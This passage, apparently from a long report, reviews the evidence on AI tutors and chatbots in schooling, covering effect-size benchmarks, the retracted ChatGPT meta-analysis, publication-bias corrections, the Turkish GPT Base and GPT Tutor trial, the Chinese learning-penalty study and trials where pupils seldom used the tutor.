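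The trials were also designed to detect effects of a size that seldom occurs. On average, they could reliably detect an effect of 0.21 SD, more than three times the mean effect they found. Their average chance of detecting a true effect of 0.06 SD was 23 per cent. With a confidence interval of average width, an estimate has to reach about 0.15 SD to be statistically significant, so a programme with a true effect of 0.06 SD will reach significance only if chance makes the estimate more than double the true effect.

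Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. They compared the hypothesis that the programme had no effect with the hypothesis that it had a positive effect, probably small and seldom above 0.4 SD. In 40 per cent of trials, neither hypothesis fitted the data even three times as well as the other, and they called these trials uninformative. Another 38 per cent favoured no effect and 23 per cent favoured a benefit. Most trials were therefore informative, but 40 per cent is a large share to be uninformative when the English trials cost about £500,000 each. Sims and colleagues extended the English data to 2025 and found that the intervals around the effect estimates had not narrowed appreciably.

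Lortie-Forgues and Inglis offer three possible reasons why the effects were so small: the research behind the programmes was unreliable, schools received or delivered a poor version of a good idea, or the trials used tests too remote from what the programmes changed. As an example of a remote test, they cite an English trial that used national examination results to evaluate a scheme for motivating pupils with payments.

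Slavin and Cheung put much of the blame on delivery. They argue that teachers find it hard to change how they work, and that researchers often greatly underestimate the help teachers need, such as coaches who visit classrooms throughout the year. A programme may then seem to fail in a large trial when in fact many pupils hardly received it. The English trials allow a rough check. The mean effect was 0.05 SD in trials run under favourable conditions and 0.01 SD in those run under ordinary conditions, with less oversight from the developers. Delivery may well matter, but the effects were small even under favourable conditions. Good delivery alone is therefore less likely to explain the large effects in developers' own studies, although those studies tested different programmes.

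Measuring an intermediate step can show where a programme failed. Sims and colleagues describe *Helping Handwriting Shine*, an eight-week course of fine motor exercises meant to make handwriting faster and more automatic, so that children could pay more attention to what they were writing. Two experiments in England found no significant improvement in writing or in writing speed, so the programme had already failed at the intermediate step. Sims and colleagues argue that a small experiment on writing speed would have revealed this sooner and for less money. The proof-comprehension research cost about £27,000, roughly a twentieth of the price of an average trial in England.

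### What counts as a large effect

Researchers have long judged effect sizes by thresholds that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s. Kraft points out that Cohen based them on a handful of small laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates, and recommended them only for want of anything better. Kraft's own benchmarks apply to causal studies of school programmes that use standardised achievement tests, and divide the effects from the 747 trials into approximate thirds:

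| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Kraft | under 0.05 | 0.05 to under 0.20 | 0.20 or more |

It is reasonable to call 0.20 SD large because, by the fifth grade, pupils' achievement rises by only about 0.40 SD or less in a school year, and schooling accounts for perhaps 40 per cent of that. For big preregistered trials with broad tests, Kraft would call even 0.15 or 0.10 SD large.

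Kraft's benchmarks compare a result with other results. To judge whether the result is worth having, Kraft also asks what the programme costs and whether ordinary schools could run it. Kraft classes costs under $500 per pupil as low and those of $4,000 or more as high, although these limits come from only 68 programmes. By this standard, software that costs a few dollars per pupil could be a good buy even with an effect of 0.05 SD. Most of the trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis collected would have been unlikely to detect an effect that small.

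Any set of benchmarks relies on 0.20 SD in one study meaning roughly the same as 0.20 SD in another. Adrian Simpson, an education researcher, disputed this in 2017, arguing that researchers can legitimately change an effect size through their choice of sample and test. In one of Kraft's examples, a tutoring programme in Chicago had an effect of 0.23 SD when researchers divided the gain by the spread of scores in the comparison group, and 0.19 SD when they used the national spread. Pupils in the study had more similar scores than American pupils in general, so dividing the same gain by their spread gave a larger effect size.

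Rossiter and colleagues found much larger distortions in studies of early reading in low- and middle-income countries. Many of these studies count how many words a child reads correctly in a minute. Although this unit should mean much the same everywhere, one extra word per minute equalled anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 SD. The highest values tend to come from places where many children cannot read at all. Their scores bunch near zero, so the standard deviation is tiny and a very small gain becomes a large effect.

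Two programmes in Arabic show how standardising effects can change a ranking. A programme in Yemen had a larger standardised effect than one in Egypt (1.12 SD against 0.86), but the Yemeni children gained 2.5 words per minute and the Egyptian children 12.6. Among 85 positive results, the Yemeni one drops from 5th place to 58th when the ranking uses words per minute instead of standard deviations. This case is extreme. The two rankings agree fairly well across all 85 results, with a correlation of 0.82, so standardised effects are still informative about which programmes did better.

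Rossiter and colleagues ask researchers to report the raw gain and the spread of scores alongside effect sizes, which would let readers see what children can now do. Only 23 per cent of the 171 peer-reviewed papers they examined gave both raw and standardised effects. Raw gains would still depend on how closely the test matched what the programme taught. In the 40-item example, the gain would be six items on one test and one on the other, and a reader would need to know how many of the items the programme had taught.

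## The retracted ChatGPT meta-analysis and publication bias

A school that distrusts any single study can turn to a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published one on ChatGPT in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 SD, enough to move the median student to about the 81st percentile. That effect is larger than the one Kulik and Fletcher found for software built for tutoring. The reported effects on students' perceptions of their learning and on higher-order thinking were about half as large.

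Wang and Fan suggested that governments could introduce policies to promote ChatGPT in education. The paper made a *Forbes* list of AI research that everyone should read, and readers had opened it 492,000 times by the following spring, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). Other researchers cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

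Six days after Wang and Fan published their meta-analysis, František Bartoš and colleagues posted a reanalysis of the same data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (2025). Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues note in *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) that the reanalysis received only a fraction of the original's attention. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi complained that Wang and Fan had not assessed the quality of the 51 studies, 33 of which had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. Another critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, reported many errors in the numbers copied from the original studies, inconsistent reporting, and faults in the analysis. These critics wrote to Wang and Fan, and when two weeks of correspondence had settled nothing, they urged the journal's editors to consider a retraction.

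The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. The notice, which GovTech quotes, cites "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" but doesn't identify a specific error, so outsiders can't tell which criticisms led to the retraction. The retraction doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help students. Most of the 51 studies still stand, and someone could pool them again without the copying errors. Whether the new result would be trustworthy depends on how pooling affects the errors in the studies themselves.

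### How a meta-analysis pools results

The simplest meta-analysis takes a weighted average in which precise studies count for more. If study *i* found an effect $d_i$ with standard error $SE_i$, the pooled effect is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}.$$

Suppose a small study finds an effect of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.20, and a large one finds 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05. The weights are 25 and 400, so the pooled effect is 0.13, close to the large study's result.

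This method assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, which is implausible when one class uses ChatGPT to correct grammar and another uses it as a tutor. Researchers therefore usually let the true effect vary between studies, with a standard deviation called τ (tau), and change the weights to $1/(SE_i^2 + \tau^2)$. If τ is 0.5, the weights in the example become 3.4 and 4.0, and the pooled effect rises to 0.33. The small study now counts nearly as much as the large one. So the more the true effects vary, the more any exaggeration in small studies inflates the average.

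Pooling studies reduces chance error, because some studies come out too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the studies share. If 50 studies each have a standard error of 0.20 and a shared bias that overstates the effect by 0.30, pooling them under the simple method gives a standard error of about 0.03, but the average is still about 0.30 too high. Adding more such studies only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The same would happen with pooled safety evidence if every test had the same weakness.

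### What the ChatGPT groups received

Many of the 51 studies may have made an unfair comparison. In 1983 the education researcher Richard Clark argued that a medium such as film or a computer does not itself cause learning. He thought that when pupils learn more with a new technology, it is usually because they were also taught differently. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that a medium can make certain kinds of teaching possible, and so can matter when teachers use it well. Both wanted experiments that would separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the teaching.

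In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked how often the ChatGPT studies did so. They first removed several articles from Wang and Fan's pool: a duplicate, a retracted study, one with no comparison between groups, another meta-analysis, and two in which the students had not used ChatGPT themselves. That left 46 comparisons. For each, they looked at whether both groups had the same general teaching methods, the same practice on tasks like those in the final test, and the same amount of time.

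Only three comparisons clearly met all three conditions. Another 17 clearly broke at least one, and the other 26 had too little information to tell. Where teaching methods differed, the difference nearly always favoured the ChatGPT group, which might get feedback or help with problems while the comparison group got neither. Lawson and colleagues were fairly lenient about this, counting any form of feedback for the comparison group as a match for feedback from ChatGPT.

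Some studies did not measure unaided learning. In 8 of the 36 comparisons with a direct test of performance, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the test. Lawson and colleagues also examined another meta-analysis, which included a translation study where one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT and the other did it by hand. The result may be useful to an employer considering translation with ChatGPT, but it is very little evidence of what the students had learned.

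That other meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues (2025), reported an effect of 0.70 SD, but this isn't independent support for Wang and Fan. It included 31 of their 51 articles, so many of the same flaws would affect both averages. Studies in this literature also rarely use standardised achievement tests, which tend to give smaller effects. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* reports that only 12 per cent of the studies in two recent meta-analyses, one on chatbots and one on ChatGPT, used them.

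None of this shows how much the unequal teaching inflated the average. Of the 18 comparisons in which ChatGPT users learned significantly more on a fair test, two had comparable groups, six did not, and ten could not be classified. With so many unclassified, nobody can check whether comparisons between unequal groups gave larger effects than those between comparable groups.

A trial's usefulness also depends on what the school wants to know. A school can use a fair trial of ChatGPT combined with extra feedback and extra practice to decide whether to adopt the whole package. The same trial is little use for choosing between buying the software and paying teachers to give more feedback, because the feedback might have worked just as well without the software.

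### How selective publication creates an effect

Publication bias can inflate an average even if every study in the pool is fair. Suppose many research teams test a tutor whose true effect is 0.10 SD. Each trial has a standard error of 0.20, roughly what a simple trial with two groups of 50 students would have. Journals publish only the results that are significantly above zero, so an estimate must exceed 1.96 × 0.20, or 0.39, to appear in print. About 7 per cent of the trials get there by luck. Their average is

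$$0.10 + 0.20 \times \frac{\varphi(1.46)}{1 - \Phi(1.46)} \approx 0.48,$$

where 1.46 is the distance from the true effect to the threshold in standard errors, $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve at that point and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below it. Every published estimate is nearly four times the true effect or more, although no team did anything wrong.

The same calculation for other true effects shows how little the published average then reveals:

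| True effect (SD) | Share of trials published | Average published effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 7% | 0.48 |
| 0.30 | 32% | 0.52 |

A reader who saw only the published trials could hardly tell a useless tutor from a very good one.

Real journals publish some disappointing results, so the bias is usually weaker than this, but it can still be large. *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* (Ropovik, Adamkovic and Greger, 2021) gives an example from psychology, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A meta-analysis of 198 effects found an average of 0.62 SD, and 85 per cent of the effects were statistically significant. When 23 laboratories then ran the same preregistered experiment, they found an overall effect of 0.04, which was not significant.

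Ropovik and colleagues also surveyed 110 meta-analyses that two leading education journals had published between 2016 and 2020. Forty-four of them included an estimate corrected for publication bias, but only four based their conclusions on it. Wang and Fan's paper was unusual in being retracted, but ignoring publication bias was common in the field.

### Correcting for the missing studies

A correction for publication bias infers what the unpublished studies found from the published ones. One common kind, a selection model, tests for a sudden drop in the number of results just short of significance. If researchers published everything, there would be no reason for such a drop. The model uses the drop to estimate how much less likely a non-significant result was to be published. If it was one-tenth as likely as a significant one, each published non-significant result represents roughly ten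 that were found.

Another kind uses the fact that selection distorts small studies most. If trials of the tutor in the example had a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.20, about half would be significant and their published average would be 0.14 instead of 0.48. Researchers can plot effects against standard errors, fit a line, and extend it to a standard error of zero, where a perfectly precise study would lie.

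Both methods can go wrong. The second treats the whole difference between small and large studies as bias, so it would also remove any real benefit that came from more careful delivery in the small ones. A selection model depends on having the right rule for which results get published. It also assumes that researchers didn't try several analyses and report the one that reached significance, which they sometimes do. According to Ropovik and colleagues, no widely used method can handle selective publication and selective analysis together.

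In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), Bartoš and colleagues applied corrections to a much larger body of evidence, 1,840 effect sizes from the individual studies behind 67 meta-analyses of AI and learning. Since nobody knows which correction is right, they averaged the results of several statistical models. They found strong evidence of severe publication bias, and the adjusted mean effect was 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted one. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.000 to 0.323 SD, which means the true mean has a 95 per cent probability of being in that range if the models are right.

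The effect of 0.196 SD comes mostly from narrow tests and from comparisons like those Lawson and colleagues examined, and correcting for missing studies does not fix these weaknesses in the published ones. An effect of that size would still be worth having if it came from ordinary schools and broad examinations.

### Why the average says little about one school

The credible interval describes the average effect over all the different tools, subjects and classrooms. A school will get the effect of one tool in its own classrooms. The relevant range is the prediction interval, which covers the true effect in a new study drawn from the same varied population. It is approximately

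$$\hat{\mu} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE_{\hat{\mu}}^2}.$$

Adding studies reduces $SE_{\hat{\mu}}$, the uncertainty about the average effect, and so narrows the credible interval, but it does not reduce τ, because τ is how much the effects really differ. Bartoš and colleagues found a prediction interval from −1.521 to 1.908 SD. An effect at the low end would move the median student down to about the 6th percentile, and an effect at the high end would move that student up to about the 97th.

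The width of that interval implies a τ of nearly 0.9. If the effects were normally distributed, about 41 per cent would be negative, even though the average is positive.

That doesn't mean a school has a 41 per cent chance of harming its pupils. It is hard to believe that using a chatbot for a few weeks often raises or lowers achievement by more than a full standard deviation. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in tests and comparison groups, and some may come from errors. But the school can't tell how much of the spread these explain, so the average is a poor forecast of how its own tutor will affect achievement.

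Bartoš and colleagues looked for subgroups of studies in which AI had consistent benefits and found none. Studies published after 2023 had much the same results as earlier ones. We would expect later results to be better if better models were improving learning, but noise in the studies may be hiding the improvement.

### When the corrections disagree

Strohmaier and colleagues find a much more favourable result for mathematics. They update their meta-analysis every two months, which lets them remove studies that turn out to be faulty. When a study looks untrustworthy, they contact its researchers and exclude it if they get no reply. The November 2026 version has 37 studies with 6,061 participants and an average effect of 0.52 SD, with a credible interval from 0.32 to 0.72. They found no evidence of publication bias, and correcting for it anyway gave an estimate of 0.50.

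However, the corrected interval runs from 0.00 to 0.72, so it includes both no effect and the 0.196 that Bartoš and colleagues found. The mathematics studies also vary a great deal. The variation that Strohmaier and colleagues report within and between studies implies a prediction interval of roughly −0.6 to 1.7.

The review did find a pattern that could guide a school. The effect was 0.68 SD when the same teacher taught both groups and one also used AI, and 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher. It was also larger with more hours of use. This seems to favor adding AI to lessons and keeping the teacher. But Clark's argument suggests that the students may have benefited from extra help that they could have had in some other form. The review can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares different studies and examines one characteristic at a time.

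*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning in programming* (2026) found no sign of publication bias and still put the effect on learning at only 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. One of its two checks for bias, trim and fill, estimated that no studies were missing. Ropovik and colleagues consider that method unreliable because its estimates stay too high under publication bias. They also warn that tests for bias often miss it when there are few studies, and that even the best corrections can fail when effects vary widely. Effects do vary widely in research on AI and learning, so 0.196 is better read as evidence that the unadjusted average is much too high than as a good estimate of the true average.

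Bartoš and colleagues wrote that a positive effect of AI on learning was "a priori plausible" (quoted in Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*), but that the existing studies could not support recommendations to schools. They had already called for high-quality preregistered experiments in their reanalysis of Wang and Fan's data.

### Choosing the best of many results

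Preregistration and full publication would still leave a problem for anyone who picks a product by its results. Suppose ten AI tutors each have a true effect of 0.10 SD, and researchers run one trial of each, with a standard error of 0.20, and publish all ten results. The average of the ten will be about right, but the highest will, on average, be about 0.41, because the top result is likely to be the one with the most luck. A school that buys the top-scoring tutor will get 0.10, as it would have from any of the others. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winning bidder often pays too much.

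The Education Endowment Foundation's trials show how strong the winner's curse can be even when all results are published. Adrian Simpson modelled the 106 randomised trials the Foundation had published by March 2021. He found that an estimate that only just reached significance was likely to be about two and a half times too large and had roughly a 16 per cent chance of pointing in the wrong direction. Simpson treated benefits and harms as equally likely before seeing the result, which may be slightly too pessimistic for programmes the Foundation chose because they looked promising.

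The curse can also rank programmes in the wrong order, because luck affects imprecise results more. In the Foundation's trials, a reading programme called Butterfly Phonics had a larger but less precisely measured effect than a scheme that used graduates as coaches. After adjustment, the expected effect was 0.19 SD for Butterfly Phonics and 0.30 SD for the coaching scheme.

A funder can avoid the winner's curse by running a new trial of the winning programme and judging the programme on that result alone. The second estimate may also be wrong by chance, but it is as likely to be too low as too high, because nobody selected it for being high.

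## Students who practise with AI and are tested without it

In eight of the ChatGPT studies that Lawson and colleagues checked, students could still use ChatGPT during the final test. A field experiment in a Turkish high school shows how much that can matter. An ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on mathematics practice problems but lowered their scores on the exam that followed, which they took without AI.

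*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute sessions held in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. The paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem required the same idea as one of the practice problems. Outside graders marked the practice and the exam, and both counted towards students' grades.

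The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. The comparison classes had their textbooks and notes. A second group also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model, but its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, both supplied by teachers, and a rule to give hints and never the full answer. The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions. Their main analysis covers 839 students.

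| Marks out of 100 | Practice, with any AI available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Each AI group's figure is the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect, adjusted for earlier grades. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The exam loss was 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.35). The loss was 5.4 marks in this analysis but 3.5 in the simpler one that Bastani and colleagues had preregistered, so its size is less certain than its direction.

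GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent but made no detectable difference to exam scores. The uncertainty range for the exam effect runs from about −0.11 to 0.08 SD, so the sessions could have had a benefit as large as the 0.06 SD typical of big school trials, but not much larger. A company with only the practice data could truthfully have advertised the 127 per cent rise.

### What an assisted score adds together

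A score earned with the chatbot open, *A*, is the sum of the marks the student could have earned alone, *s*, and the marks the chatbot adds, *c*:

$$A = s + c.$$

In the comparison classes *c* is zero, so *s* is 28.4. Suppose that the GPT Base students would have been 5.4 marks behind in practice too if someone had taken away their laptops. Their own skill would then account for 23.0 marks, and the chatbot for the rest:

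$$42.1 = 23.0 + 19.1.$$

The chatbot adds 19.1 marks and the students lose 5.4, but the practice score shows only the net gain of 13.7. This split is illustrative, because the practice and exam problems were different and any loss of learning built up during the session. The practice score alone can't rule out that the students had learned more than the comparison group, since 33.4 marks from their own ability and 8.7 from the chatbot would also total 42.1.

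A student who can get an answer by asking a chatbot has less reason to work it out, and working it out is how the student's skill, *s*, grows. More help from the chatbot during practice can therefore leave the student with less skill in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues looked for signs that this had happened. They asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its errors lowered practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that its faulty reasoning lowered scores on the matching exam problems, as it should have if it had misled students. Arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, even though students who followed the working should have caught more of them. Both findings suggest that students were copying, as do the message logs. GPT Base users mostly pasted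 in the question or asked for the answer, while GPT Tutor users increasingly tried answers of their own.

### What the students believed

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. The GPT Base group did worse than the comparison group but did not rate its learning or performance any lower. The GPT Tutor group thought it had done better in the exam than the comparison group, but it had not. Software developers have also judged AI's effect on their own speed too favourably.

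Both AI groups were also willing to give up roughly two to four more minutes of exam time than the comparison group in exchange for the chatbot's help. This was sensible, since the chatbot would probably have raised their marks, but it is weak evidence of what they had learned. A school that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the harm from GPT Base and credited GPT Tutor with a gain that did not exist.

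### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

The Turkish exam took place in one school, straight after practice, so it can't show what happens over months. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China, using up to 30 months of school records. The students decided for themselves whether to use AI and which tools to use, and by June 2025 about 80 per cent were using one. The researchers compared how scores changed after a student started using AI with how they changed over the same months among students who never did. This difference-in-differences method works only if the two groups' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way. Before adoption, their exam scores differed by about 0.2 per cent and rose and fell together.

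Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 per cent higher and their monthly closed-book exam scores were 20 per cent lower. They spent about 45 minutes on an assignment, down from 64. Students who had started at least two years earlier scored 18 per cent lower on the college entrance exam and 24 per cent lower on the high-school entrance exam. Outside experts write and mark the entrance exams, but this evidence is weaker because there were too few results per student to check for earlier trends.

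Most of the loss was among students who seemed to be handing their homework to the AI. Of the students who had used it for more than five months, 81 per cent finished assignments faster than the quickest non-users. Users who spent as long on assignments as non-users scored about as well as them in exams. That doesn't prove that spending longer on homework would reverse the loss, because students who kept working may have differed in other ways, such as having stricter parents.

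The loss in mathematics was 0.84 standard deviations (SD) in China and 0.19 in Turkey. Strömberg and colleagues note that their 20 per cent is close to the 17 per cent in Turkey, but a percentage of the average mark depends on how hard the test is, so the two results are less similar than they look. A loss of 0.84 SD is more than pupils in the upper years of primary school gain in two years, and saving two or three hours of homework a week seems unlikely to cause it. The researchers suggest that students also outsourced smaller tasks and then learned less from lessons.

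Alternatively, students may have turned to AI when they were already losing interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls this large almost never happened to students who weren't using AI, even in 2022 and 2023, when most students weren't using it. Students reported from memory when they started using AI, but the school platform recorded their homework times, which changed at the same point. AI probably lowered exam scores, though perhaps by less than the estimate.

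### Why other trials disagree

The AI Hub for Education at Stanford found the same split in the 20 causal papers it reviewed in March 2026. Students did better at mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it. Tools with guardrails looked more promising than general chatbots. In its November update, which covered 52 papers, the Hub still warned against generalising the findings across American schools.

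Some of the newer results are worse than the Turkish ones. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 University of Maryland instructors, who taught 2,379 students, to have an AI tutor on their course pages or not. Where they could compare sections of the same course, the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Homework scores didn't rise, and students participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Final grades usually include coursework, so they are not a pure test of unaided skill, and 30 instructors is a small number to randomise.

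In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) found that studying with AI replaced other study but did not change average exam performance. Students who pasted practice questions into the chatbot attempted more of them but did worse in the final exam.

An ordinary chatbot can also help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it under supervision, some with AI and some without. All of them then took tests without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 SD higher immediately afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. In an earlier version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes attributed part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

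Two favourable trials have had more attention. At Harvard, Kestin, Miller and colleagues taught each physics student one topic in class and another at home with a purpose-built AI tutor, and tested them after each lesson. The class was a demanding comparison because students solved and discussed problems instead of listening to a lecture. The researchers wrote in their preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), that students learned "more than twice as much in less time" with the tutor, but changed this to "significantly more" in the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Students using the tutor also worked alone and at their own pace, which may have helped them whether or not an AI was teaching. Tests so soon after the lessons also can't show what students would remember at the end of the course.

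*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports the other trial, which took place in nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The trial offered first-year senior secondary students twelve after-school English sessions of 90 minutes over six weeks. Students worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while a teacher kept them on task. The comparison group had only its normal lessons. The overall effect on a paper test at the end of the six weeks was 0.31 SD, but the test included questions on AI and digital skills, which students offered the sessions had much more chance to learn. The effect on English alone was 0.24 SD. On the schools' own English exam, which covered more than the programme had taught, the effect was 0.21 SD.

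That last result is the most impressive, because neither the World Bank nor its evaluators wrote the exam. But students who went to every session had 18 more hours of supervised English than the comparison group, and the trial can't show whether they learned more with Copilot than they would have with a textbook in those hours. Many students also missed the final test. Of the students offered the programme, 64 per cent took it, against 50 per cent of the comparison group. De Simone and colleagues still found positive effects after allowing for this difference. Without the largest school, the overall effect drops from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

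The researchers cite Bloom's two-sigma problem at the start of their paper and later predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full school year of sessions. They get this prediction by extending a six-week trend in a straight line, and nobody has tested it. San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the paper for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure, which confirms the calculations but does not change the study's comparison group.

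| Study | Comparison condition | Test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Same practice time with books and notes | Problems matched to the practice | None |
| Kestin and colleagues | Active-learning class | The lesson's topic | None |
| De Simone and colleagues | Normal lessons, no extra sessions | English, AI and digital skills; also the school's English exam | End of the six weeks for the main test |
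| Contractor and Reyes | Same task without AI | Knowledge of the topic | None, and one week |

The results of these trials are compatible if the effect of AI depends on which work it replaces. In Nigeria, sessions with AI were in addition to normal lessons. In Turkey, the chatbot replaced practice that students would otherwise have done themselves, and in China, AI shortened homework. Contractor and Reyes kept students in the room, so students could use the time they saved on writing to learn the topic. No trial has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also differ in age group, subject and model.

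It would also limit what guardrails can achieve. The Turkish students could open only the assigned chatbot on their laptops. At home, a student whose AI tutor refuses to give the answer can ask another chatbot. Where schools supply a tutor, many students hardly use it. Strömberg and colleagues point out that free or cheap tutoring tools already exist in China, and that most students in their data chose general chatbots instead.

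### When the tool will always be there

Testing students without AI may be artificial, since adults will have it at work. Perhaps schools should care about what people can do with AI, as they came to do with calculators. Bastani and colleagues answer that chatbots cover a much wider range of skills than calculators and make far more mistakes, so users need enough skill to check the answers. The point about mistakes gets weaker as models improve, and how much it matters depends on how often the tool is wrong at the task in question and how much harm an error does.

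For some decisions, such as an employer's choice of translation software, the objection is right. Even then, the employer needs to know how well the software does alone to tell what the translator adds. In Turkey, a student who copied every answer from GPT Base would have got about half right, so an average practice score of 42 doesn't show that the students contributed anything. (The comparison is rough, because graders could give marks for partly correct work.) In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people using an assistant did better than the assistant alone.

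A school deciding whether to renew an AI tutor needs to test students without it, preferably some weeks later, and compare them with a group that spent the same time practising in another way. The same goes for a teacher deciding whether a pupil is ready for the next topic, since later topics build on what the pupil can do without looking it up.

Neither measure is enough to tell whether someone can be trusted to catch the tool's mistakes. To test that, researchers need to give people problems that they know the tool gets wrong, and let them use the tool. People who supervise a stronger AI system will likewise always have AI help and will have errors to find. Their assisted accuracy is the right outcome to measure, but if relying on the assistant weakens their own skill, a short experiment will miss it. To detect that, researchers would have to test the same people without help at the start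 and again after months of assisted work.

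## Two randomised trials of AI tutors that students seldom used

Testing students without AI shows what they can do alone, but researchers still have to decide whose scores to compare. When a school offers an AI tutor, some students use it every week and others never open it. Judging the tutor only by the students who used it as intended can overstate its effect, because students who choose to do extra mathematics would probably have done better than their classmates anyway.

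Educational software has long had this problem. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, cites a rule of thumb that only about 5 per cent of students use a product as its makers direct. The rest either don't log in at home or sit idle during the class time set aside for it. Laurence Holt called this the "five percent problem" in a 2024 Education Next article. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) note in *One Click Away* that the largest effects reported for such software often come from that small group.

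Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor, did better than most at getting pupils to use it. In 2025–26 a school district in Deer Valley, Arizona, rolled it out to 6,000 middle-school pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on an end-of-year standardised test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Barshay reports that half the pupils solved that many, but that only 6 per cent used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation.

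Pupils' use of Goblins was not randomised, so motivation could explain both the use and the scores. Even a weak link between the two would be enough. Suppose Goblins taught pupils nothing, but those one standard deviation (SD) above average in use would have scored 0.07 SD higher anyway than similar pupils with average use. If use is normally distributed, the busier half's average use is 1.6 SD above the other half's, so the busier half would score 1.6 × 0.07 = 0.11 SD higher.

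The company says the study compared Goblins users with similar classmates who had the same teachers, which accounts for differences between teachers but not for differences in motivation. The bias could also run the other way, because some teachers may have chosen pupils who were struggling in ways that earlier scores did not capture. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial. The company behind Goblins attributes a gain of about 0.24 SD to doing two problems a week, more than twice the figure Barshay gives, and says pupils who did around ten a week progressed almost two school years in one.

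A tutor that does nothing can appear more effective when an analysis counts only its heavier users. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes randomised trials of an AI tutor in GCSE science, a course for pupils in England up to age 16. An earlier evaluation had narrowed the tutored group to pupils who answered at least 10, then 20, then 30 questions, and the estimated effect grew each time. The researchers say it is unsafe to interpret this pattern as causal. In the example above, where the tutor does nothing, the half of tutored pupils who used it most would outscore the whole comparison group by 0.06 SD, the top quarter by 0.09 and the top twentieth by 0.14.

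Low use can also hide a benefit. Carly Robinson and colleagues studied an AI literacy tutor in two American school districts that expected pupils to use it for two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. For comparison, Oreopoulos and Low cite an average gain of about 0.005 SD per hour for mathematics practice on Khan Academy, a free learning website. At that rate, five minutes a week for 30 weeks would raise scores by about 0.01 SD, which hardly any trial could detect. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026).

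### From the effect of assignment to the effect on users

A randomised trial can avoid the problem by comparing everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, whatever they did afterwards. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the effect of assignment, also called the intention-to-treat effect. This is usually the figure a school needs, because a school that buys a tutor can't guarantee that its pupils will use it.

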